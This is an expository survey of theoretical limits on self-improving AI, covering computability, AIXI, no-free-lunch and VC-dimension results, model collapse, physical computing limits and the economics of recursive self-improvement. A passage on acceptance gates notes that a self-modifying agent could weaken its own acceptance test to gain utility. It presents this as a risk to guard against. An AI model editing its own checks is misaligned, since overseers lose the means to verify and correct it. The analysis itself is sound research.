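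Training on finite data cannot take a digital system beyond what programs can compute, even if the data came from a source that can answer questions no program can. Suppose such a source has given the correct answer to whether each of a thousand programs halts. A programmer can store those answers as a table in an ordinary program. It will be right about those thousand programs, but there is still no program that solves the halting problem for all the others. To go beyond what programs can compute, the system would need continuing access to the source.

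Nobody knows whether the physical world contains a source of this kind. Schmidhuber noted in 2003 that some physicists had suggested it might, but he sided with computer scientists who replied that nothing observed so far requires more than ordinary computability. This is an argument from simplicity, so it doesn't rule out such a source.

Questioning a person or device cannot show whether it exceeds computation either. As Lu points out, any finite list of answers could come from a computable source, such as one that gives those answers and says "no" to every other question. The list could also come from an uncomputable source, such as the solution of the halting problem with a few entries changed to match. Evidence that a person or device exceeds computation would have to come from a theory of how it works.

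Human teachers may be indispensable for a different reason, which is that they can supply information the system lacks. Suppose a person privately chooses one of two goals, and everything the system can observe is the same in both cases. Then no amount of computation can guarantee the right choice, but one truthful message from that person is enough to identify the goal. Lu adds that the halting problem implies neither that self-improving systems always need people nor that people can solve it.

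### Learners and programs that are best only in theory

Hutter's AIXI is often described as an ideal learner. It relies on a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, which gives a sequence $x$ of observed bits the weight

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \text{ whose output starts with } x} 2^{-|p|},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. Short programs count for more, so simple explanations dominate. AIXI applies the same idea to environments that react to its actions, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

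No program can compute these weights exactly, because a program that has printed only the beginning of $x$ might print the rest later or might run forever without doing so. Running all programs for longer and longer, and adding each one's weight once it has printed $x$, gives a total that rises towards $M(x)$, but in general nobody can tell how far the total still is from $M(x)$.

An ideal predictor has to be uncomputable. For any program that always finishes and predicts the next bit of a sequence, there is a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the program's prediction. This sequence is computable, yet the predictor gets every bit wrong. Self-modification doesn't help, because by the closure theorem a predictor that rewrites itself is still equivalent to one fixed program. Solomonoff's method would soon predict the sequence without error, which it can do only because it is uncomputable.

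The rising total shows that programs can approach some uncomputable quantities. A quantity is limit computable if some program can keep revising an estimate that converges on the true value, as in the example where "runs forever" changes to "halts". In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue that any useful ideal must be at least limit computable, and prove that AIXI as usually defined is not.

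One reason is that when two actions are equally good, the estimates of their values may keep overtaking each other, so that the program's choice never settles. The other reason is that the usual definition counts only futures in which the environment's program keeps producing output forever, which is even harder to determine than whether a program halts.

Leike and Hutter solve the second problem by defining the value of an action one step at a time. They solve the first by accepting any action whose value is within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best. The agent can then keep its present choice until another looks clearly better, so it switches only finitely often. The resulting policy is limit computable but not computable, so no general method can tell when the agent has settled on a good enough action.

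A "best possible" program may also not exist, since Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some computable problems have no fastest program. In one version of his speed-up theorem, if a program solves such a problem in $f(n)$ steps on inputs of size $n$, another program solves it in at most $\log_2 f(n)$ steps on all large enough inputs. On one such input, the first program might take $2^{65536}$ steps, the second 65,536 and a third 16.

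The speedup on any particular input must end, because no running time can shrink forever. Later programs are therefore faster only on larger and larger inputs. They also get longer, and *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* notes that the sequence of ever faster programs is uncomputable. No method, even a self-modifying one, could therefore generate the whole sequence, and a self-improving system could work on such a problem forever without reaching a best program.

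Blum's theorem doesn't rule out Hutter's method. *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* (Hutter, 2000) explains that the method is nearly as fast as the fastest program among those that have a proof of correctness. Blum also constructed his problems specifically to have no fastest program, so the theorem doesn't imply that sorting lists or recognising images lacks one.

### Yampolskiy's arguments

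*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) collects many arguments against software that keeps improving its own ability to improve. The arguments range from theorems to loose analogies.

The list includes Rice's theorem, which Yampolskiy applies only to a search through arbitrary programs, accepting that programs designed for a purpose avoid the problem. It also includes Löb's theorem, which has limited consequences for the Gödel machine. In another genuine result, Matt Mahoney showed that the $n$th program in a self-improving sequence contains only about $\log n$ bits more information than the first, because the first program and $n$ determine it. This limits how much information the sequence can add without outside input, but not how fast or useful the programs can become.

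Some of the other arguments rest on plausible assumptions that don't fully support their conclusions. Many computer scientists believe, without a proof, that certain classes of problem have no efficient exact solution. Yampolskiy infers from this that progress on such problems will come only from more hardware. But the belief concerns the hardest cases as problems grow, so better methods could still solve typical cases faster or find better approximate solutions.

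He also argues that a system needs all its memory to model itself, which leaves none to record the result. This is a fair objection to a complete simulation that must fit inside the system it simulates, but self-improvement does not require such a simulation. The Gödel machine reasons about its own code without simulating every step, and the Darwin Gödel Machine tests an altered copy of an agent by running it.

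Yampolskiy attempts a formal proof by contradiction. Suppose a program $R$ cannot solve a problem $X$, but modifies itself and then solves $X$. The modification was part of what $R$ did, so $R$ could solve $X$ all along, which contradicts the assumption.

"Can solve" has two senses in the argument. If it means that the whole process, including rewrites, eventually solves $X$, the argument is correct and is a special case of the closure theorem. If it means that the program can solve $X$ as it stands, in the time allowed, there is no contradiction. For example, a program that fails to answer questions within a one-minute limit could spend a day building a table of answers, and then answer each question in a second. If the argument were valid in this second sense, it would also prove that no program can learn anything.

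Several other items are practical worries, such as undetected bugs that build up over generations, or a rewrite that makes a system better at chess but worse at poker. Experiments are needed to tell whether these problems stop a particular system. When Yampolskiy wrote, he knew of no working software that improved its own ability to improve. The hyperagents whose meta agents also produced better graders for mathematics are at least a limited example of such software.

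Yampolskiy also conjectures that self-improving systems aiming at superintelligence will all converge on the same design, a computable relative of AIXI. He expects each system to look for the smallest program with the greatest possible ability. He says this would fail, for example, if intelligence has no upper limit or if several programs tie for smallest. Computability adds another difficulty, since no general procedure can find the shortest program with a given behaviour. Two systems could settle on different programs, and both might remain unable to establish that a shorter one exists.

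## What data and information rule out

A learner may not have enough data to tell which candidate rule is right, even when every candidate is a short program that always finishes. Lu's learner needed three answers to pick out one of eight rules, and rewriting itself would not have removed that need. Learning theory studies how much data a learner needs, and information theory describes the limits on what it can find out by processing the data it already has.

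### No free lunch

Consider the functions that turn two bits into one. There are four inputs and two possible outputs for each, so there are $2^4 = 16$ functions. A learner sees the outputs for three inputs and has to predict the fourth. If it has seen three zeros, two functions fit:

| Input | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0 | 0 | 0 | ? |
| "Always 0" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Both bits are 1" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

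Suppose a learner sees a function's outputs, each 0 or 1, for three of the four possible inputs and must predict the output for the fourth. There are 16 such functions, and each of the eight possible sets of observations fits two of them, which disagree about the fourth input. Any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. Every learner is therefore right for exactly 8 of the 16 functions, so none does better than a coin toss on average over all of them.

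This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in general form in the 1990s. As with the closure theorem, a learner does not benefit from rewriting its own update rule, because the whole process is still one procedure.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, applies the theorem to the choice between learners. In cross-validation, a researcher tests several learners on data set aside for the purpose and picks the best, while in anti-cross-validation the researcher picks the worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two methods do equally well on inputs outside the data. The Darwin Gödel Machine's acceptance test resembles cross-validation, so it also relies on the assumption that agents which do well on the tested tasks will do well on others. Wolpert notes that nobody disputes this kind of assumption, but nobody has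 stated it mathematically.

Wolpert also took his results to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject that interpretation in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021). Giving all 16 functions equal weight amounts to assuming that a separate fair coin toss decides each output, and nobody can predict a coin toss from earlier ones. Averaging this way therefore assumes that learning is impossible. They take the theorem to show that every learner working from data alone needs an inductive bias, a preference among rules that fit the data equally well.

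The equal weighting is strange because nearly all the weight goes to functions with no pattern to learn. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A function of 20 bits has a table of about a million outputs, and there are so few short programs that fewer than one in a thousand of these tables has a Kolmogorov complexity even ten bits below the table's own length. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about, by contrast, share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks have biases that suit it.

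### Where meta-learning gains and loses

A meta-learner can acquire its bias from experience. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2011) assumes an environment of related tasks and proves, under certain restrictions, that a bias which works on enough of them will also work on new tasks from the same environment. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020) describes bounds on the number of tasks and the number of examples per task.

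Suppose all the training tasks are two-bit functions that ignore the second bit. There are four such functions: always 0, always 1, copy the first bit, and flip the first bit. A meta-learner that has learned this pattern needs only two examples of a new task, one for 00 and one for 10, to determine all four outputs. A learner without this bias needs all four examples.

If the function instead outputs 1 only when the two bits differ, the meta-learner receives 0 for 00 and 1 for 10, infers that the function copies the first bit, and gets both remaining inputs wrong. Guessing would get one right on average. Over all 16 functions, the gains and losses relative to guessing cancel exactly.

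Wolpert expresses the general point as a sum over problems $f$. If $P(f)$ is the probability of meeting a problem and $s_A(f)$ is algorithm $A$'s score on it, the expected score is

$$\sum_f P(f)\, s_A(f).$$

Meta-learning raises $s_A$ for some problems and lowers it for others, so it helps only if the problems that come up are the ones for which it raises $s_A$. A system could try to learn $P(f)$ from past problems, but predicting future problems from past ones is itself a learning problem, so the same theorem applies.

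New tasks can differ from past ones in their starting states, the effects of actions and their rewards. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives an error bound with a separate measure of each change. For example, RL² failed when the controls were reversed, which changed the effects of actions. Designers cannot use the bound to predict which changes to expect, and the choice of varied games for learning DiscoRL's rules was in effect a guess about that.

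According to *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), the no-free-lunch theorem does not cover co-evolution, in which candidates develop by competing with one another, and where some methods are better on average than others.

### VC dimension

Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms take two inputs: the data and a family of predictors to choose from. The family contains the bias, and theory can then guarantee that the algorithm will do nearly as well as the family's best member. How much data this takes depends on the family's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension.

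A family of predictors *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points 0 or 1, some predictor in the family produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the family shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. For example, predictors that label a number 1 if it is at or above some cut-off, and 0 otherwise, have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label but can never label the smaller of two points 1 and the larger 0. Predictors that label everything inside an interval 1, and everything outside it 0, have VC dimension 2, because they can give any two points any labels but cannot label three points 1, 0, 1 in increasing order.

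On a shattered set, the counting argument from the 16 functions applies again. Every labelling is still possible, so the labels a learner has seen tell it nothing about the rest. If the VC dimension is a finite number $K$, however, a learner that picks the predictor with the fewest errors on $m$ independent examples will, with probability at least $1-\delta$, have an error rate that exceeds the family's best by at most about

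$$\sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

This holds for any distribution the examples come from. Families with such a guarantee are called PAC learnable, for "probably approximately correct". Ignoring constants and the logarithm, a family with $K = 10$ needs about 1,000 examples to reduce the excess error to 0.1, and one with $K = 1{,}000$ needs about 100,000.

### When the family itself can grow

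A self-modifying learner can change the family of predictors it chooses from. Its reachable family is the set of all predictors it could end up with under its own rule for accepting changes. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove that the guarantee still holds for every distribution under self-modification if and only if the reachable family has a finite VC dimension.

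Both directions of the proof use classical results. If the dimension is finite, the usual bound covers the whole reachable family at once, so it holds however the learner moves within the family. If the dimension is infinite, the family shatters sets of every size, so for any number of examples, there is some distribution that requires more.

The bound has to hold for the whole reachable family together. If a coding agent contains only one program at any moment, its family at that moment has one member and therefore a VC dimension of zero. But if its edits could eventually lead to any program, its reachable family would shatter every finite set of inputs.

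In Wang and colleagues' main example, a learner labels numbers between −1 and 1 by the sign of a polynomial. It can change how it fits the polynomial, which leaves the set of available polynomials unchanged. It can also raise the degree by one whenever this increases its utility on the evidence so far. Polynomials of degree $d$ can cross zero up to $d$ times, so they can produce any labelling of $d+1$ points but cannot produce alternating labels on $d+2$. The VC dimension is therefore $d+1$, and it grows by one each time the learner raises the degree.

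Suppose coin tosses decide the labels of 20 points. Each increase in degree may improve the learner's fit, and by degree 19 it can match all 20 labels, but its error on new points is still 50%. A fixed limit on the degree would keep the reachable family finite in dimension and restore the guarantee, although it would not make coin tosses predictable.

The theorem limits how fast the family can safely grow with data, but it sets no final size. Suppose that a learner with $m$ examples may use a family of dimension up to $\sqrt m$. With 10,000 examples, the limit is 100 and the error term is about 0.1. With a million examples, the limit is 1,000 and the error term is about 0.03. The family can keep growing while the guarantee improves, as long as data keeps arriving. Wang and colleagues describe this as a sequence of guarantees, one for each amount of data.

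A real machine can reach only a finite family of predictors. To shatter $k$ points, a family needs at least $2^k$ predictors, so programs of at most $L$ bits have a VC dimension of at most $L$. For a gigabyte of code, this bound is eight billion. The guarantee still holds, but it may take many billions of examples to be useful. For systems like hyperagents, which can write any program that fits in memory, the ratio of capacity to data is more informative than whether the dimension is finite.

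A learner can also lose its guarantee by reducing its own memory. In another result from Wang and colleagues, a learner must find a cut-off that could be any whole number. This family of cut-offs has VC dimension 1 and is easy to learn with ordinary memory. If the learner moves itself to a machine with only $N$ possible states, it can produce at most $N$ different predictors, so for most cut-offs none of them will be right.

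### Two gates for accepting changes

Wang and colleagues propose an acceptance test with two conditions, or gates. The *capacity gate* admits a change only if all the predictors it makes available belong to a reference family of dimension at most $K$, which someone has fixed in advance. The *validation gate* uses $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training. If $\hat R$ is the error rate on these examples, the new predictor must satisfy

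$$\hat R_{\text{new}} \le \hat R_{\text{old}} - (2\varepsilon + \tau), \qquad \varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{K+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest likely gap between a measured error rate and the true one, and $\tau$ is the real improvement the designer wants. The factor of 2 is there because each of the two measurements can be off by $\varepsilon$. Take $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.02$. If the old predictor's measured error is 0.20, the new one's must be 0.16 or less. In the worst case, the old predictor's true error is 0.19 and the new one's is 0.17, an improvement of 0.02.

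The learner can reuse the same validation examples for any number of changes, because $\varepsilon$ covers every predictor in the reference family at once. This requires fixing the family and the thresholds before anyone looks at the examples.

Each accepted change lowers the true error by at least $\tau$, so the number of accepted changes is at most

$$\frac{R_0 - R^*}{\tau},$$

where $R_0$ is the starting error and $R^*$ is the lowest error in the reference family. With a starting error of 0.30, a best achievable error of 0.10 and a margin of 0.02, the learner can accept at most $0.20/0.02 = 10$ changes. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the real maximum is even lower. The measured error can fall only from 0.31 to 0.09 and must fall by 0.04 each time, which leaves room for five changes. More data would allow a smaller $\varepsilon$ or a larger reference family with a lower $R^*$, and so more changes.

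Reaching this certainty with $K = 100$ and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 takes about a million validation examples. With the Darwin Gödel Machine's 60 tasks, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.13 even for $K = 1$, so a change would have to raise the success rate by more than 25 percentage points to pass. A statistical test designed to compare just two agents could detect smaller gains, but it would not protect against luck over many rounds of selection.

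The guarantee also depends on assumptions that many self-improving systems violate. The examples must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, but a curious agent chooses what it observes, and a deployed agent may alter the world it learns from. If a system edits its tools, memory and model together, the capacity limit has to cover every combination of them. Wang and colleagues say that finding a practical measure of capacity for such combinations is an open problem.

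Above all, the gates must stay in force, because an agent that can edit its own acceptance test may gain utility by weakening it. Wang and colleagues suggest making the test unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every edit to the test to keep the same capacity limit. Under the last option, the rule that restricts edits must itself be protected, and so must whatever protects it. They do not claim to have solved this regress. Schmidhuber's 1994 system made the test unchangeable.

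### Why large networks learn anyway

Large neural networks often have enough parameters to fit random labels, yet they predict new data well. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the worst possible distribution. Wang and colleagues attribute the networks' success to favourable biases, training methods that tend towards simpler solutions, and structure in real data.

The polynomial learner can benefit in the same way if it may use any degree but always picks the lowest one that fits its data. If a single cut-off produced the labels, it will choose degree 1 and predict new points well, even though its family has infinite VC dimension. It will still fail if coin tosses produced the labels.

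A self-modifying system could therefore keep improving far beyond what the theorem guarantees. But the risk the theorem identifies applies most directly to such a system, because the system may edit the preferences that made it generalise. Wang and colleagues also prove that self-modification can destroy learnability, but for that result they assume a utility that rewards capacity itself, which few designers would choose. Without that reward, nothing forces capacity to grow, though a loose acceptance test may still allow it to.

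### Computing alone adds few bits

Information theory limits even a learner with perfect biases. Take a deterministic program that receives no input after it starts. Anyone can describe its entire memory after $t$ steps by giving the program, its starting data and the number $t$:

$$K(\text{state after } t \text{ steps}) \le K(\text{program and starting data}) + \log_2 t + \text{a small term}.$$

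Here $K$ stands for Kolmogorov complexity, not VC dimension. The small term covers the instructions for running the program and marking where the number ends. A million steps add about 20 bits and a billion billion steps about 60. The limit holds no matter how often the program rewrites itself, and it extends Mahoney's result on sequences of self-improving programs.

A related result, the data-processing inequality, concerns information about the outside world. If $M$ is some unknown fact, $D$ is everything the system has observed or been told, and $Y$ is whatever it computes from $D$, then

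$$I(M;Y) \le I(M;D),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Suppose that 16 mechanisms could explain a disease, all equally likely, and that the data always narrow them down to four. The data then contain two of the four bits needed to identify the mechanism. No method of analysis, including one the system invents for itself, can extract a third. Tossing coins adds bits to the system's memory, but they are bits about the coins.

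### Making implied knowledge usable

These limits seem to rule out what AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, achieved. It learned to play chess, Go and shogi at a superhuman level by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules and the training algorithm fit in a short description, so by the first inequality its final weights contain little more information than that description.

The inequality doesn't account for how much computing a learner must do. The rules of chess determine which moves are best, much as a product of two large primes determines both primes, but finding either answer takes a great deal of computation. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, illustrate the difference with a list of $n$ positions, one of which holds a 1. The complete list determines where the 1 is, which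 is 10 bits of information if $n = 1{,}024$. A learner with time to read only half of the list has a 50% chance of finding the 1. Otherwise it rules out half the positions, which is worth 1 bit, so on average it gains 5.5 bits. With more time, its average gain approaches 10 bits but never exceeds it.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of information for observers with limited computing time. Among all probabilistic models $P$ that run within a time limit $T$, take the one with the shortest total description of the data $X$:

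$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\Big\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}.$$

The first term is the length of the model, and the second is the number of bits needed to specify the data given the model. Finzi and colleagues call their values at the minimum *epiplexity*, the structure the observer can learn, and *time-bounded entropy*, the part that looks random to that observer.

A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short seed into a long sequence, shows how much the time limit matters. If the seed has 256 bits, someone with unlimited time could try every seed, so a million bits of output contain only 256 bits of information. If the generator is secure, no fast program can distinguish the output from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a fast observer, almost all of the million bits then count as random and almost none as structure worth learning. A short computation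 has therefore created a large amount of apparent information, nearly all of it noise to that observer.

Other computations do create something to learn. Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and that all update by one rule. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours, which gives eight cases and so 256 possible rules. They started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first:

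| Rule | Course of training | Randomness | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly reaches the best possible predictions | Low | Low |
| 30 | Makes no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | Keeps improving slowly | Medium | High |

Each of the three rules fits in eight bits, and all three take the same amount of computation to run. For a system that makes its own training data, which process it uses therefore matters more than how much data it produces.

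Epiplexity does not settle how far a closed system can go. Finzi and colleagues stress that structure learned from one source may be useless for another task. Their two methods of estimating epiplexity can give values that differ several-fold, although they usually rank datasets similarly. Even under a standard cryptographic assumption, they prove only that some data have epiplexity that grows with the logarithm of the data's size, far slower than the growth they see in some natural data.

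Self-play can turn a game's rules into skill because the rules determine everything about the game. But however strong AlphaZero became, it would have to see some of its next opponent's games to learn which opening that opponent prefers, because the rules don't contain that information.

### Training on one's own output

A generative model can produce as much training data as anyone wants, so it may seem that it could improve by training on its own output. Suppose that a model with distribution $Q$ produces unlimited data and a successor with distribution $R$ learns to predict it. As Zenil and colleagues show, the successor's expected loss is

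$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[-\log R(x)] = H(Q) + D(Q, R),$$

where $H(Q)$ is the entropy of $Q$ and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Only the second term depends on the successor, and it is smallest when $R = Q$. The best possible student of the model is an exact copy, so perfect self-imitation changes nothing.

With a finite sample, the copy is worse. Suppose that each generation draws $N$ answers from the current model and that their frequencies become the next model's probabilities $q_i$. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity by the chance that two random answers differ, $V = 1 - \sum_i q_i^2$. On average each generation keeps a fraction $1 - 1/N$ of it:

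$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{next}}] = \Big(1-\frac1N\Big)V.$$

If two answers are equally likely at the start, the diversity $V$ is 0.5. With samples of 10, the expected diversity falls to about 0.17 after ten generations and below 0.003 after fifty. With samples of 1,000, it is still about 0.48 after fifty generations.

Rare answers disappear first. An answer with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and once it is gone, no later generation can produce it. Eventually only one answer remains. Each answer's probability stays the same on average from one generation to the next, so a right answer that starts at 60% has a 60% chance of being the one that remains.

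The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) defines model collapse as a process in which models trained on earlier models' output gradually lose information about the original data and its variety. Resampling alone favours no particular answer, but in the collapses researchers observed under self-grading, the reward pushed the model towards agreement with itself.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that model collapse would limit even a system with a perfect model of itself. This is right for pure resampling, because knowing its own weights does not help a system recover an answer missing from its sample. But the conclusion depends on replacing all the old data with new output. Zenil and colleagues note that studies that kept the old data, corrected the new data or mixed in real data often found no such decline.

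### What fresh data and checkers change

Suppose that each new generation mixes a share $\alpha_t$ of data from an outside source $P$ with its own output. Ignoring sampling noise, Zenil and colleagues write

$$Q_{t+1} = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_t.$$

Each generation multiplies the remaining difference from $P$ by $1-\alpha_t$. With 10% outside data in each generation, about 35% of the difference is left after ten generations and about 0.5% after fifty.

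The outside share can even shrink toward zero, but the original difference disappears only if the shares add up to infinity. If the share is 1/2 in the first generation, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the difference remains after 99 generations, and the remainder keeps shrinking toward zero. If the share is 1/4, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the difference never disappears. With finite samples, the number of outside examples per generation must also keep growing so that sampling noise does not outweigh the correction.

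This only brings the model closer to its source. If $P$ is human writing, the model gets better at imitating it, including its mistakes. To do better than its source, a system needs some way of selecting.

For example, a model might answer a certain kind of question correctly 30% of the time. A checker passes 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, and the next model is trained to imitate the answers that pass. Accuracy rises to 79% after one round and 97% after two, without any new examples from people. If the checker passes right and wrong answers at the same rate, accuracy stays at 30%. If it passes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, as a model may when it grades mistakes it often makes itself, accuracy falls.

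Such a checker need not contain facts about the world. A Python interpreter or a proof checker is a fairly short program whose results follow from fixed rules. Like self-play, a checker of this kind makes implied knowledge usable, as Python did in Absolute Zero.

### How indispensable is outside data?

Whether a self-improving system needs outside data depends on what it is learning. By the data-processing inequality, it cannot learn facts that its own data does not determine unless it gets outside data. To work out the consequences of rules it already has, such as those of chess or formal mathematics, it needs only computing time and a criterion of success that does not change to match its own output.

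Zenil and colleagues claim in their paper's subtitle that self-improvement and the Singularity (runaway progress by machines that design better machines) are "not near" without what they call symbolic model synthesis. Their argument in the text is more careful, and they describe it as narrower than a universal impossibility theorem. They count any system that builds and tests explicit models, equations or programs as doing such synthesis, including a neural network. A coding agent that writes programs and runs tests on them already does some of this. The mathematics shows that imitation alone has no direction of improvement, but it does not establish how soon systems that also test their ideas will improve.

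Outside data need not come from people. Zenil and colleagues distinguish a system that works without human help from one that is cut off from the world. A machine that reads instruments and runs its own experiments could be fully autonomous and still continually receive new evidence. They consider the hardest case to be open-ended science, where there is no fixed score and the system must help design the tests that could prove it wrong.

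## What physics and available resources rule out

A machine that runs its own experiments still needs energy, memory and time. Schmidhuber, in his question about self-improving machines, makes an exception for the limits of physics, and physicists have calculated several of them. These limits are far above what today's computers can do, but they still rule out trying every possible program, the simplest way to find a better one.

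### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. A memory cell that holds an unknown bit can be in either of two states, and after erasure it is in a single known one. Two different states of a closed system never turn into the same state, so the difference has to survive somewhere else, as random motion in the surroundings. At temperature $T$ this takes at least

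$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2,$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per bit.

According to Nvidia's 2024 specifications, its B200 processor performs about $2.25 \times 10^{15}$ sixteen-bit additions or multiplications per second and uses up to 1,000 watts. That is about $4.4 \times 10^{-13}$ joules per operation, or 150 million times Landauer's minimum. This comparison exaggerates the room for improvement, because a single multiplication erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, the gap shrinks to a factor of 150,000. Wires and leaking current also waste energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu took these into account in a 2023 paper on the energy efficiency of microprocessors and estimated that the present type of chip could become only about 200 times more efficient.

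Landauer's bound applies to erasing information, not to computation in general. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four input pairs, so the inputs can't be recovered from a 0. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. For example, it can replace the bits $a$ and $b$ with $a$ and their sum modulo 2, and doing this twice restores the original pair. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can run reversibly. The computer records every step, copies the answer, and then runs backwards, which returns the record to blank without erasing information.

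In principle, there is no minimum energy per operation. In practice, a machine has to erase errors to correct them, and a learner with limited memory must delete old observations to make room for new ones. Reversible circuits also save the most energy when they run slowly.

### A perfect one-kilogram computer

In 2000 Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, calculated how fast a computer could be if its engineers made no compromises. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy $E$ needs a certain minimum time to change into a state that a measurement can reliably tell from the old one. This limits the number of operations per second to

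$$\frac{2E}{\pi\hbar},$$

where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. One kilogram of matter contains $E = mc^2$, or about $9 \times 10^{16}$ joules, which allows $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second. Reaching this speed would mean using all of the computer's mass as energy for computing. Lloyd's one-litre version would run at nearly 600 million kelvin.

Memory has a limit too. Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981 that a region of radius $R$ containing energy $E$ can hold at most

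$$I \le \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

bits, where $c$ is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a ball with a radius of 10 centimetres, the bound is about $2.6 \times 10^{42}$ bits. Lloyd's estimate for his own machine, based on ordinary thermodynamics, was far lower, at about $10^{31}$ bits. Both numbers are finite, so no physical machine has the unlimited memory that a universal programming language assumes.

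### How far exhaustive search gets

Suppose that Lloyd's computer looks for a better program by trying them all, and spends just one operation on each. In a year it tries about $1.7 \times 10^{58}$ programs, or roughly $2^{193}$. That is enough for every program of 193 bits, which is about 24 characters of text. Weaker and stronger machines compare as follows, with one operation or one erased bit per program:

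| Computer, running for a year | Programs tried | Length covered |
|---|---|---|
| One gigawatt of B200 processors | $7 \times 10^{28}$ | 96 bits |
| One gigawatt at Landauer's limit, 300 kelvin | $1 \times 10^{37}$ | 123 bits |
| Lloyd's one kilogram | $1.7 \times 10^{58}$ | 193 bits |
| The mass of the Sun at Lloyd's limit | $3 \times 10^{88}$ | 294 bits |

Turning the Sun into a perfect computer therefore adds about 100 bits, or a dozen characters. A quantum computer using Lov Grover's search method could find one item among $N$ in about $\sqrt N$ steps. This would double the program length that Lloyd's one-kilogram computer can cover, to about 386 bits, but provably no quantum method searches an unstructured list much faster than Grover's. All these figures are overestimates, because testing a useful program takes far more than one operation.

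Even a learner limited only by physics therefore needs good guesses about which programs to try. Levin's universal search needs them too, because it gives long programs very little time. If earlier experience raises the probability of the right 400-bit program from $2^{-400}$ to $2^{-40}$, about a trillion trials are enough. In code-editing agents, the language model supplies the guesses.

### When progress feeds on itself

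Companies that build AI systems run short of chips, electricity and time long before they approach Lloyd's limit. Better AI can help them use these resources more efficiently, and the improved systems can then help with the next round of research. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when the help outweighs the growing difficulty. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, $A$, which doubles when training a model to a given level takes half as much computation. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Let $\dot A$ be the speed at which $A$ increases and $C$ the capability of the AI systems. An elasticity $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ is the percentage change in $Y$ that follows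 from a 1% change in $X$. With the number of people and chips held fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\;\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The left-hand side is the total percentage change in $\dot A$ when $A$ rises by 1%. Its first term measures the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors, this effect is well below 1, which is why steady progress there has needed more and more researchers. The product measures the feedback through AI, in which better algorithms make more capable systems and those systems find better algorithms.

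The threshold is 1 because growth is measured as a percentage of $A$. Suppose $A$ is growing at 100% a year and then doubles. If the total elasticity is 0.5, $\dot A$ rises by a factor of 1.41, so the growth rate falls to 71%. If the elasticity is 1.2, $\dot A$ rises by a factor of 2.30, so the growth rate rises to 115%.

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would lead to an "intelligence explosion". But progress might not accelerate even if research were fully automated, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the machines improve. Progress could also accelerate while people are still involved in the research.

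### Chips, power and waiting

The condition can also hold for a while and then fail. Suppose training has two stages that each use one unit of computation, and AI research keeps reducing the computation needed for one stage but cannot improve the other. The total falls from two units towards one, so efficiency at most doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts.

Experiments are another possible bottleneck. One estimate is that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and that most of the rest went to experiments. If a ten-week project consists of five weeks of thinking and programming and five weeks of waiting for results, it would still take five weeks even if AI did the thinking and programming instantly. Better researchers might choose more informative experiments and need fewer of them, but nobody has good measurements of how far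 judgement can replace computing power. One attempt to estimate this from changes in prices was inconclusive.

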